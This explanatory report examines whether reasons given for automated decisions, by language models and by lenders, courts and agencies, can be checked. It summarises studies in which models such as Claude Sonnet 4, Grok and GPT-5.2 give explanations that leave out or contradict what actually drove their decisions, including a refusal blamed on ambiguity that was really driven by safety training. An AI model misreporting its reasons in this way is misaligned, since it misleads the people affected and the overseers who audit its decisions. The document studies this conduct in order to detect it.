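Arcuschin and colleagues tested decisions much closer to real refusals. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, acted as a loan officer for 2,500 invented applications, a recruiter for 1,336 résumés and an admissions officer for 1,500 invented students. The researchers had another language model read 30 files from each task and propose traits that might matter, rather than choosing the traits themselves. Software then produced two versions of each file that differed only in the trait being tested.

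As an invented example of how the researchers measured a trait's effect, suppose a model reads 2,500 pairs of applications that differ in that trait. It approves only the first version in 150 pairs and only the second in 60. If the trait were irrelevant, the two counts should be about equal. Instead, the model approves the first version 90 more times, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. The researchers reported a trait as an omitted influence if the difference was too large to be chance and the model had cited the trait in no more than 30% of the pairs where its decision changed.

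In one pair of applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other, and gave the same debt-to-income ratio to explain both decisions. It described the ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across all 2,500 pairs, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

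The refused applicant could have confirmed that her ratio was correct, but she would have had no reason to suspect that anything else was involved without seeing the other application.

Some of the other effects did not involve protected groups. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written loan applications more often than informal ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, without giving writing style as a reason. An applicant refused for informal writing could easily have rewritten her application. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of this kind and leave others to judge which are unfair.

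Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic traits far more often than the other models. It mentioned one trait related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But on loans it tended to add that such traits were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts a dismissal as a mention, so it would not record an omission if a model called a trait irrelevant and then let it affect the decision, even though this false denial is arguably worse for the applicant than not mentioning the trait.

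The researchers partly checked the method against known answers by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide it. The method detected 85% of these hidden preferences. Its main weakness is that the two versions of a file may differ in more than the trait being tested. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed traits for this reason, but some flawed pairs may have remained.

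### Asking what would have changed the decision

A loan officer could ask the model for a counterfactual, a change in the facts that would change its answer, instead of a reason. That seems safer, because anyone who can run the model can test the counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on seven models with three simple tasks. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, given facts such as her age and education. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of facts, so they knew exactly where its answer changed and could check its counterfactuals against that.

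| | Asked for a change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes that reversed the answer (income task) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Proposals that found the smallest change that works (all tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models could propose any change, they mostly proposed very large ones. Asked what would make it predict a price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. Such an answer is true but unhelpful, like telling the woman with the $3,000 income that the lender would have approved her if she had been a millionaire. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to change the prediction, and a loan applicant who followed advice like that would be refused again.

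When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed proposals failed under every wording, so unstable answers don't explain the failures.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for large models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to judge how two sentences were related. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to try to change its own answer, and classified the edited text. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

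The tasks probably account for the difference. Changing "terrible" to "great" will reverse most verdicts on a film, whereas finding the smallest sufficient change in age or blood pressure requires finding a threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close each edit was to the original text, not how close it was to the smallest edit that would have worked. So their large models may be able to identify which words matter but not how much change is enough.

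They also found that an explanation can look better while being worse. When they told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and more closely matched what people had marked as important, but reversed the model's answer less often. A deployer that chose its prompt only by reading the results would probably have picked this one.

### Self-explanations help to predict behaviour

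Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the best case for self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that if an explanation reflects how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from seven sets of data. For example, a model read a description of a patient, predicted whether he had heart disease and explained why. A second model then had to guess what the first would answer about another patient, who differed in at most two facts. It guessed once knowing only the first model's answer and once with the explanation as well. If A is the share of correct guesses, the score is

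(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without).

If the second model guesses right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have corrected 9 of every 30 wrong guesses, for a score of 30%. A score below zero would mean the explanations made the guesses worse.

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%, across 7,000 pairs of cases and five guessing models. Scores ranged by subject from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

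To test whether a model's own explanations helped more than any sensible explanation would, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model of a different family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. But for the GPT-5 models, the borrowed explanations scored 31.7% and their own 35.9%, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have supplied.

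Some explanations were misleading. For between 5.8% and 15.1% of the pairs, depending on which model wrote the explanation, all five guessing models were wrong after reading it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that with equal numbers it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle.

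### Why both sets of results can be right

The encouraging and discouraging studies measure different things. If a model attributes a refusal to high debts, a reader can guess that it would approve someone with almost none. She will get many such guesses right, so the explanation will score well. But she can't tell from it what the model would do at a debt ratio of 41%, and it seems she can't find out by asking the model either.

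An explanation can also be useful on average and still omit something important. Religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by less than four percentage points. Someone who knew how the model treated debts and income, but not that religion affected its decisions, could still predict most of them correctly, so an explanation that left religion out could earn a good score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average, which may give too little assurance where the worst cases matter. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about a single decision, which may be one of those worst cases.

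The subject matter also differs. Most of their questions gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything, and in the income task the misleading explanations were associated with education and occupation, not with race or sex. These results do not show whether explanations would be as informative from a model trained in ways that favour concealment.

A lender could reasonably use a model's self-explanations to help decide which traits to test. If the model cites the applicant's short time in her job, the lender can change that fact, run the case again and see whether the decision changes. But the lender also has to test traits the model doesn't mention, since they may have affected the decision too.

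### Are these tests fair to language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, agrees that the faithfulness of self-explanations is doubtful but argues that the usual tests can't establish this. Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so a changed decision may be due to chance. They also react to trivial differences, such as a missing comma, so adding a sentence about religion might change a decision for reasons unrelated to religion. Removing information also may not remove its influence. Models have still classified a text's sentiment after researchers deleted every word that expressed any.

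These are strong objections to a single comparison. An applicant learns very little if her refusal turns into an approval when she deletes one line. The objections are weaker against the larger studies. Matton and colleagues ran each question 50 times. A stray comma should change decisions in both directions about equally, but the sentence about religion changed them mostly in one direction across 2,500 pairs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoided unnatural text by using real records instead of edited ones.

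According to the same paper, asking a model to explain itself can change what it decides. If a lender gets a decision without an explanation from one run, then uses a different prompt to generate the explanation, that explanation may be for a decision the model would not have made in the second run.

### When an assistant declines a request

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also make decisions about requests. When an assistant replies "I can't help with that," it may be unable to do the task, perhaps because it can't open the file, or it may be able to do the task but a rule prohibits it. The user needs to know which in order to decide what to do next. She can convert a file that won't open, but if a rule is in the way, she might explain what the task is for or take it to a person.

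OpenAI and Anthropic publish general rules for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) covers its general-access Claude models, but not all of it fits the versions Anthropic builds for specialised uses.

Under Claude's constitution, Claude "does not need to share its reasons for declining" if it judges that prudent, but it should be open about the fact that it isn't helping. It also shouldn't deliberately do a worse job while implying that this is its best. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the clause in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks this is a good rule for people as well.

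By the same logic, Claude shouldn't say it can't do something when it is refusing to. A user who reads "I won't help with this part" knows Claude has refused and can look elsewhere, but she may rely on a deliberately poor summary. The clause describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and only tests can show how closely Claude follows it.

If an assistant does give a reason, the user can test it more easily than a loan applicant can, because she can send the request again. Suppose a social worker asks for a summary of a case file, and the assistant declines because the file contains personal information. She can change the file and try again:

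| What she changes | What the assistant does | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the names and addresses | Writes the summary | The stated reason fits |
| Removes the names and addresses | Declines again | Something else also stands in the way, or the stated reason was wrong |
| Keeps the names but removes a paragraph about an overdose | Writes the summary | Personal information alone was not enough for a refusal |

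She should start a new conversation each time, because otherwise the model continues from text that includes the earlier refusal. She should also repeat each version, since one different answer may be due to chance.

Matton and colleagues found a case like the last row. They described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always declined to choose. The two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the details about wealth, both GPT models frequently named the man who had asked for help, even though the question was still ambiguous, so ambiguity alone didn't explain their refusals. The researchers think safety training had taught the models to avoid judgments about social groups, which the explanations didn't mention. Claude still declined to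 choose, so the test didn't contradict its stated reason.

Declining to call a poor man incompetent is good behaviour, so the wrong reason did no harm in this example. A wrong reason would matter to a user with a legitimate question about poverty. If the assistant tells her that the question is ambiguous, she will add detail, even though the assistant is refusing because of a word she could have left out.

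### The case for giving no reason

Someone who wants help with a crime can also use the social worker's method. He can read each refusal, remove the stated problem from his request and try again. A detailed reason saves him some of the work, just as a list of missing permissions helps an intruder.

A reason can also be insulting. If an assistant tells a toxicology student that it declined because her question resembled a poisoner's, it has more or less accused her of bad intent. Some refusals also follow confidential instructions from the business that runs the assistant, and the business may have agreed with a client not to reveal them.

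If, as the test results suggest, a model's account of its reasons is often incomplete and sometimes wrong, a plain "I won't help with this" may mislead people less than a confident explanation, because it makes no claim about why the model refused.

But a user who gets no reason can't correct a misunderstanding, and most users who are refused are not criminals. The assistant can often say which part of the task it won't do, and whether more context might help, without revealing exactly what triggered the refusal. The student could then explain that she is preparing for an exam.

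Withholding a reason is hardest to defend when the person can't go elsewhere. If a benefits office's assistant declines to accept a claim, the claimant has no other office to try. The office should therefore set the grounds for declining a claim in advance and have ordinary software check them one by one. It should then tell the claimant which ground applied, rather than rely on the assistant to explain its decision.

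## What must a decision log contain for a reason to be checked later?

Checking a reason months later depends on what the deployer recorded at the time. A decision log records the inputs, system version, outputs and human steps behind a decision as it is made. Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that designers must plan for later checks from the start, because tools added to a finished system can prove much less.

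Here is an entry for the woman with the $3,000 income. Her lender has a debt limit of 40%, requires two years in the same job, and uses a model that scores each applicant from 0 to 1. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Income $3,000 a month; debt payments $1,380 a month, including $240 for a car loan; four years in job; postcode | The fact: whether the software used a ratio of 46% |
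| Source of each input | Debts: credit bureau file, downloaded 3 March, 10:14. Everything else: application form | The fact: where a wrong figure came from |
| Versions | Rules version 12, scoring model version 4 | The rule: whether the limit was 40% that day |
| Checks run, in order | Debt limit: failed. Time in job: passed. Score: passed | The link: whether the debt rule led to the refusal |
| Score and threshold | 0.71; approval requires more than 0.65 | The counterfactual: whether her score would also have stopped her |
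| Human steps | Officer opened the case at 10:31:05, saw the ratio and the word "refuse", did not open the credit file, confirmed at 10:31:40 | The link: whether the officer could have had another reason |
| Text sent | "Your debt payments were 46% of your income, our limit is 40%, and at 40% you would have been approved." Sent 4 March, 09:02 | All four claims, because nobody could prove what the lender had claimed |

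The lender has to copy the inputs into the log. If it stores only a link to the credit file, and the bureau later deletes the repaid car loan, a reviewer will find a ratio of 38% and may think the software miscalculated.

The list of checks can easily be incomplete, because many programs save time by stopping at the first rule an applicant fails. The log would then show that she failed the debt limit, but not whether she would have passed the other checks, so it couldn't support the claim that she would have been approved with a debt ratio of 40%. Even a full entry leaves a little doubt, because the model may use the debt ratio too. Someone would have to run the application again at 40% to be sure.

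The officer spent 35 seconds on the case. That doesn't prove she was careless, but she can't have refused the applicant because of something in a file she never opened.

### Three kinds of record

People use "log" to mean a record of events, a stored copy that lets someone run the decision again, or a written rationale.

A record of events lists what happened and when: the application arrived at 10:14, the software recommended refusal at 10:15, and the officer confirmed at 10:31. It can show that the software gave its recommendation before the officer decided, but not why the software recommended refusal.

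With a stored copy of the exact inputs, rules, model and settings, an auditor can remove the car loan from the application, run it again and see whether the lender would have approved it. She can also test whether facts the lender never mentioned, such as the postcode, affected the decision.

A written rationale, such as "Refused, debt too high for income", commits the deployer to a reason before anyone challenges the decision. A specific note in Imran Ilyas's visa file would have shown whether the officer had thought of the missing itinerary. But a rationale is only another stated reason. An officer may write one from habit or to protect herself, so someone still has to compare it with the events and the stored copy.

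If a language model wrote the note explaining a decision, the log should identify the model, the prompt it received, and whether it also made the decision. Models often leave out a fact that changed their decision, but a reader may assume the note is as reliable as the timestamps and version numbers beside it.

If a language model made the decision, the stored copy needs all the text it received, including the lender's standing instructions and every document the model fetched. If a rerun fetches today's credit file instead of using the stored one, it tests a different application. The lender should also keep any reasoning the model wrote before its answer, because influences missing from the answer sometimes appear there.

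### What the law requires companies to keep

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record, throughout its lifetime, events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system works in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article lists minimum contents, including the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. It specifies no minimum contents for credit or hiring systems.

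Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The Digital Omnibus postponed all three articles, so they apply to lending, hiring and the other areas in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

These duties are to log events, so an employer could arguably comply with a log that shows its system scored an application at 10:15 and ranked it 212th but doesn't explain the rank. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so someone who asks after seven months may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log.

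Regulation B comes closer to requiring a record of reasons. A lender must keep a consumer's application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, and the notice with its stated reasons for 25 months after telling her the result. Under the official commentary, a lender that decides by computer, using only the items entered into the system, may keep just those items. So the inputs and the notice should survive. But the retention rule doesn't list the model version or the order of the checks, which someone would need to test whether the stated reason led to the refusal. An applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the lender may discard the records before she sues, unless it already knows of an investigation or lawsuit.

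Colorado's Act requires deployers to keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a decision. These records "may include" version identifiers, changelogs and notes on changes made to reduce risks. Developers have a similar duty. The clause doesn't mention inputs, scores or reasons.

A company may still need to keep inputs and scores to meet its other duties. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would have let people request every input about them and their final score. If someone corrected her data and asked for reconsideration, the company would have had to repeat the decision process with the correct data. The draft didn't specify which version of the software to use. If the lender has retrained its model since March, an approval in June might be due to the corrected debt or to the new model.

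The same draft came closest to a duty to record reasons, though only for human reviews that a person requests after an adverse decision. For each review, the company would have had to keep:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training;
- the times of the review;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the person sent;
- the reviewer's access to the software's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors;
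- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output;
- a written justification.

The list covers the evidence available to the reviewer, who may not have read all of it. The times are a partial check, since she could not have read 60 pages in two minutes. The Department revised the draft in October and adopted final rules in November, which may differ from the draft.

The October draft also gave companies a reason to record the original decision in detail. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), evidence that a recruiter had not consulted the software's output could help rebut the draft's presumption of influence. A company that kept no record of what its recruiters opened would struggle to provide that evidence.

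Retention periods vary widely. California now requires employers to keep personnel and employment records for four years, up from two, according to Mondaq's *California’s New AI and Automated Decision Rules*.

### Sealing a record

A log is poor evidence if the deployer can edit it after a complaint. A lender could change the debt limit in its March records, or add a reason it thought of in June.

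Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments, which work like a sealed envelope that anyone can hold but only the owner can open. One common way to make them uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Write H for the hash function, m for the log entry and k for a long random number. The lender then proceeds as follows:

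1. When it makes the decision, it saves m and k and calculates the commitment c = H(k, m).
2. It publishes c, or sends it to a regulator, in a way that fixes the date.
3. If the applicant later sues, it gives m and k to the court.
4. The court calculates H(k, m) itself and compares the result with c.

If the two match, the lender has not changed the entry since it published c. Replacing 46% with 45%, for example, would make them differ.

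The random number k keeps the entry secret in the meantime. Without it, someone who knew most of the entry could try every plausible debt ratio, hash each version and see which one gave the published string.

A lender that makes 2,000 decisions a day can publish one string instead of 2,000 by linking its commitments in a chain. Each link combines the latest commitment with the link before it:

hₙ = H(cₙ, hₙ₋₁).

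If the lender alters entry 500, link 500 and every later link change. This alone gives little protection, because the lender could recalculate the whole chain in seconds. But if the lender publishes the last link every evening, the recalculated chain will no longer match what it published. To check entry 500, a court needs that entry with its random number, the link before it, and the later commitments up to the published link, but not anybody else's application. The lender can still change an entry before publishing that evening's link, so it should publish more often if an hour's delay could matter.

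A commitment can also cover the decision rules. Kroll and colleagues propose that an agency commit to its policy well before it sees any cases. Otherwise a corrupt tax authority could pick the people it wanted to audit, guess what their tax returns would contain, and write a policy that selected them. If every decision refers to the same commitment, people can also tell that the agency used the same policy each time.

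### Proof without disclosure

This procedure requires the court to see the policy. Kroll and colleagues describe how to check some things without seeing it by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The usual example is two millionaires who want the richer one to pay for lunch. Such a proof lets them find out who is richer without either revealing her wealth.

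For a loan, the lender would make commitments to its policy, the applicant's data and the decision. It would then prove that the committed policy, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. It could send the applicant this proof with the refusal. It could also prove a property of the policy, for example that her score would have been the same if her sex had been different.

This would partly solve the problem of the 58-year-old woman who couldn't tell an income rule from a hidden age limit. The lender could prove, without showing her the model, that her age made no difference. But other facts, such as years since graduation, might still stand in for age. Kroll and colleagues note that these methods can be inefficient for some uses. A proof about a model with billions of parameters takes far more work than one about a short list of rules.

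### A sealed record can be false

None of this shows that a record was true when the deployer made it. The woman's entry includes a car loan she has repaid. The lender can commit to that entry, put it in a chain, and prove that its policy turns a ratio of 46% into a refusal. Every check will succeed even though her actual ratio is 38%. Only something from outside the log, such as her bank statement, can expose the mistake. Sealing a written rationale doesn't make it true either, whether an officer or a language model wrote it.

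A deployer can also misuse a commitment. Kroll and colleagues compare commitments to the board game Diplomacy, in which players write their moves in secret and hand them to a game master. Players can write gibberish, so someone has to check the moves. Likewise, a lender might commit to a meaningless file, or destroy the random number so that nobody can check the entry. A court would know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could punish the lender and assume the worst about the missing file, much as American federal courts may do when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence. A zero-knowledge proof made at the time of the decision is better, because a lender can't produce one from a meaningless file.

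A deployer might also leave a decision out of the log. Printing the commitment in the refusal letter would help, since the applicant could then demand the matching entry.

### When a second run gives a different answer

A stored copy is most useful if running it again gives the same result. Fixed rules do this easily, but software that makes random choices may not. Kroll and colleagues recommend generating all the random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, so that anyone who has it can repeat the run exactly.

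The deployer must not choose the seed, though, or it could try many and keep the one that gives the result it wants. One remedy is to derive the seed from a number the deployer committed to in advance, a number the applicant writes on her form, and an identifier that neither can easily change. The same risk arises with language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. A lender could run an application five times and log only the run that ended in a refusal. The entry would be accurate but would leave out the other four runs, so the log should number every run.

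Even with a fixed seed, a language model may give different answers to the same input. The computer rounds its calculations, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests it is processing at the time. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and then everything after it. An auditor can instead run the case many times. If the model refuses in 97 of 100 runs, the logged refusal was typical. If it refuses in 55, chance played a large part in the outcome, and a letter that gives only the applicant's debts as the reason is incomplete.

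Models also change. A lender that rents one from a developer may know its version number, but it can't rerun a decision after the developer withdraws that version. The lender could require the developer to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can sue. The logged version must also be the one that ran. Kroll and colleagues note that American polling places have often used updated, uncertified voting software instead of the certified version because of pressure to add features or fix bugs.

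### Keeping enough without keeping everything

A log detailed enough to check why someone was refused contains their debts, income and perhaps medical history, which makes it a target for thieves. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A company could use this rule as an excuse to delete awkward records early. A fixed retention period, at least as long as the time people have to sue, makes that harder.

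Storage is a smaller problem for most lenders. They can save each version of the rules and model once, and store only its version number with each decision. If the inputs and outputs of each decision take up 20 kilobytes, a million decisions fit into 20 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Language models that read long documents and call other software produce much larger records. But several applications may share the same documents, and the lender can keep one copy of each.

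Commitments make deletion easier. When the retention period ends, the lender can erase the entry and its random number but leave the commitment in the chain. The other entries remain checkable, and nobody can use the commitment to work out what the woman earned or owed.

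## How can an applicant, auditor or court test a stated reason?

An applicant can compare a stated reason with her own records, but she can't see the lender's decision log. Outside testers can submit test applications, an auditor can rerun the decision, and a court can order the lender to hand over its records.

### Checking the fact and applying again

In its letter to the woman with the $3,000 income, the lender said that her debt payments were 46% of her income and that it would have approved her at 40%. Her bank statement shows that she has repaid the car loan, so her real ratio is 38%. If she sends the lender the statement and applies again, she tests both the 46% figure and the claim that she would be approved at 40%. If the lender really rejected her for her postcode, it will refuse her again, and that would be evidence against the claim about 40%.

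Neither result is conclusive. The lender may have approved her because it had since retrained its model. It may have refused her because she has since missed a payment, or because its model treats recent applications as a negative factor. She should therefore change as little as possible and keep both letters. If the second letter gives a new reason that was already true when she first applied, the lender probably left something out of the first.

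### Two applications that differ in one fact

Civil-rights groups have long tested landlords and employers by sending them two people who differ in only one trait, such as race, and comparing the answers. The same method can test a stated reason, such as the lender's claim that it refused the 58-year-old woman with an income of 30,000 because her income was under 32,000. Testers could send one application from a 58-year-old who earns 40,000 and another from a 35-year-old who earns 30,000. If the lender approves the first and refuses the second, its decisions match the reason it gave. Any other pair of answers suggests that age plays a part.

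Two applications are enough here because the testers already suspect age. When a hidden fact changes only a few decisions, they have to send many pairs and hope that one of them exposes it. If each pair independently has a chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one of n pairs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one pair exposes the false reason | Pairs needed for an even chance | Pairs needed for a 95% chance |
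|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1.4% | 50 | 213 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

The second row uses the share of decisions that changed when Le Merrer and Trédan replaced applicants' ages in German credit records.

The pairs must be independent for this to work. If all 299 describe nurses in the same town, they may amount to little more than one test repeated. Finding no difference in 299 pairs makes it unlikely that the hidden fact changes as many as 1% of decisions, but it doesn't rule out 0.5%, which would be 500 people a year at a lender with 100,000 annual applicants.

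An applicant has only one case, so in this example her chance is 1%. She can't submit hundreds of versions of her application, because she can't change her age and mustn't lie about her income. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) call such checks infeasible for individual customers and object that they put the whole burden of proof on the customer.

If a stated rule failed in 1% of comparisons, 299 customers who each contributed one independent comparison would together have a 95% chance of finding a failure. A consumer group that pools complaints should also collect approvals, since a single approval at 45% would contradict a stated limit of 40%. But real customers differ in many ways, so their letters are better for disproving a fixed rule than for disproving an explanation that applies to only one person. A regulator can avoid this problem by demanding all the decisions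 or the software itself.

### Running the logged case again

An auditor who has the stored application and the right version of the software can test the letter directly:

1. She runs the application unchanged. If the software doesn't refuse it, the log is incomplete, the version is wrong or the software's answers vary by chance, and she has to sort that out first.
2. She changes the debt ratio from 46% to 40% and nothing else. If the software still refuses, the letter's counterfactual is false.
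3. She leaves the ratio at 40% and changes other facts until the software approves. Whatever she had to change is something the letter left out.
4. She goes back to the original record and changes facts that the letter doesn't mention, such as the postcode. If one of them reverses the refusal, it mattered too.
5. She searches the lender's other decisions for people it approved above 40%, who would disprove the rule.

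If a model has 1,000 inputs, an auditor can change each one separately in 1,000 runs, which a computer can finish quickly. But some inputs matter only in combination, and there are 499,500 possible pairs, each with many possible values, so the auditor still needs some idea of which combinations to test.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car-loan companies, some of which used models with more than a thousand variables. The companies had not checked whether their method of selecting reasons for refusal notices was accurate. Examiners told them to test it, and by January 2025 the companies had submitted reports of their own tests, which the examiners were still reviewing.

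The CFPB does not report that its examiners reran any refusals to check whether the notices were true. The examiners probably could have done so, since they had built alternative models for credit card lenders that seemed to reduce racial disparities without losing much accuracy. The CFPB also did not name the companies, so a customer could not know that her notice had come from an untested method.

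European regulators punished companies in 2025 mainly for explaining too little. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after software refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company did not tell them enough when they asked for reasons. In 2023, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 over a similar refusal, as BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) reports. In September 2025, Austria's Datenschutzbehörde ruled on a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier that had turned a customer away. PPC Land reports that the authority found the agency's automated scoring unlawful, restricted it, and ordered both companies to disclose more.

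Published accounts of these actions do not describe anyone comparing a sample of stated reasons with the decisions they were meant to explain. Such a comparison would have been the most direct test of whether the reasons were true.

A regulator can also accept an explanation too easily. In June 2020 the regulator in the German state of Hesse accepted the credit agency SCHUFA's standard list of the types of data it uses. According to PPC Land, a court in Wiesbaden rejected the regulator's view after the CJEU's ruling of February 2025.

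### Teachers' scores in Houston

If a deployer won't disclose its evidence, a court can order it to. If the deployer still doesn't, the court may infer that the evidence was unfavourable, or rule that a reason nobody can check isn't good enough. In two American cases, judges ruled against public bodies because people could not check the numbers used against them.

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. The district divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five categories, with scores below −2 in the lowest. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in 2012 it made low scores a ground for not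 renewing a teacher's contract.

A score of −2.01 is a specific reason, but no teacher could test it because SAS kept its equations and source code secret. Education Week (2017) reported that the district couldn't see how SAS calculated the scores either, and the district did not audit them. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert got far more access to the code than any teacher would have had, but he still could not reproduce the scores.

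Each teacher's score also depended on the other teachers' scores. The district told teachers that to correct one score it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change other teachers' results. A teacher who wanted to verify her own score would therefore have needed the data behind every teacher's score.

In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The appeals court in that case had held that the controllers were entitled to test their urine samples themselves, but the samples no longer existed. Smith thought the teachers were similarly entitled to test their scores. The school district replied that the Constitution doesn't let teachers put SAS out of business by exposing its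 trade secrets. Smith accepted this, but held that a public employer can't violate its employees' rights just because its algorithms are secret. He said the proper remedy was to drop the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

Smith let the teachers' claim about unfair procedure go forward, but he did not finally decide the case or find that any score was wrong. He dismissed their other claims, including one that the system was too vague. In his view, a definite rule isn't unconstitutionally vague just because it is prone to error.

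The district ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and settled the suit in October 2017. *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the teachers' union AFT, reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers can't independently test or challenge them.

### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in their communities. An assessor fills in a form about each person's needs, and software calculates an annual budget from the form. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made other adjustments.

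In July 2011 the state's health department changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but did not explain the cut, according to a case summary by Midpage. Courthouse News reports that the plaintiffs claimed cuts of up to 42%. The department called its reasons trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs.

Judge Lynn Winmill stopped the cuts and then rejected three proposed notices. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes his description of one, which told people only that several factors "may have affected their individual budget". Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports that the Ninth Circuit agreed on appeal in 2015 that a notice must give the reasons for a cut.

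The third notice was better but had a loophole. The assessor could tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities. If a care worker had told her that a man could now dress himself, she could tick the box without mentioning the care worker, and the man would not know whose account to dispute. Winmill suggested a separate box for verified changes, with a line for the assessor to explain how she had verified them.

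The plaintiffs also obtained information about the formula, which revealed much worse problems than a vague notice. The department had started with 3,512 records but built the software on only 733, because many of the others had errors or gaps. One record gave a person a budget of $24 million. The department's own staff estimated that the software set inadequate budgets for 10–15% of people, but nobody had checked the actual share. Staff had raised 62% of the software's figures that they reviewed on request, and the department had since abolished that review.

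People still could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing. They could look at its questions and answers but not copy them, because the publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would rehearse their answers. An assessor's adding mistake of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill thought a court order could protect the publisher if people used only the scoring pages they needed.

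In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), he held that both the unreliable software and the ban on the booklet violated due process. He gave the department 90 days to plan how it would:

- let people use the booklet in appeals;
- make sure that each person had a competent helper;
- define the "health and safety" standard for a higher budget;
- improve the software and test it regularly.

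A settlement the same year promised a written standard, copies of the scoring booklet and clearer notices, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The state has yet to introduce a fair new system, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Idaho had also considered a replacement assessment whose publisher bars Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, another judge held that withholding the manual throughout the process, and especially during appeals, "defies logic".

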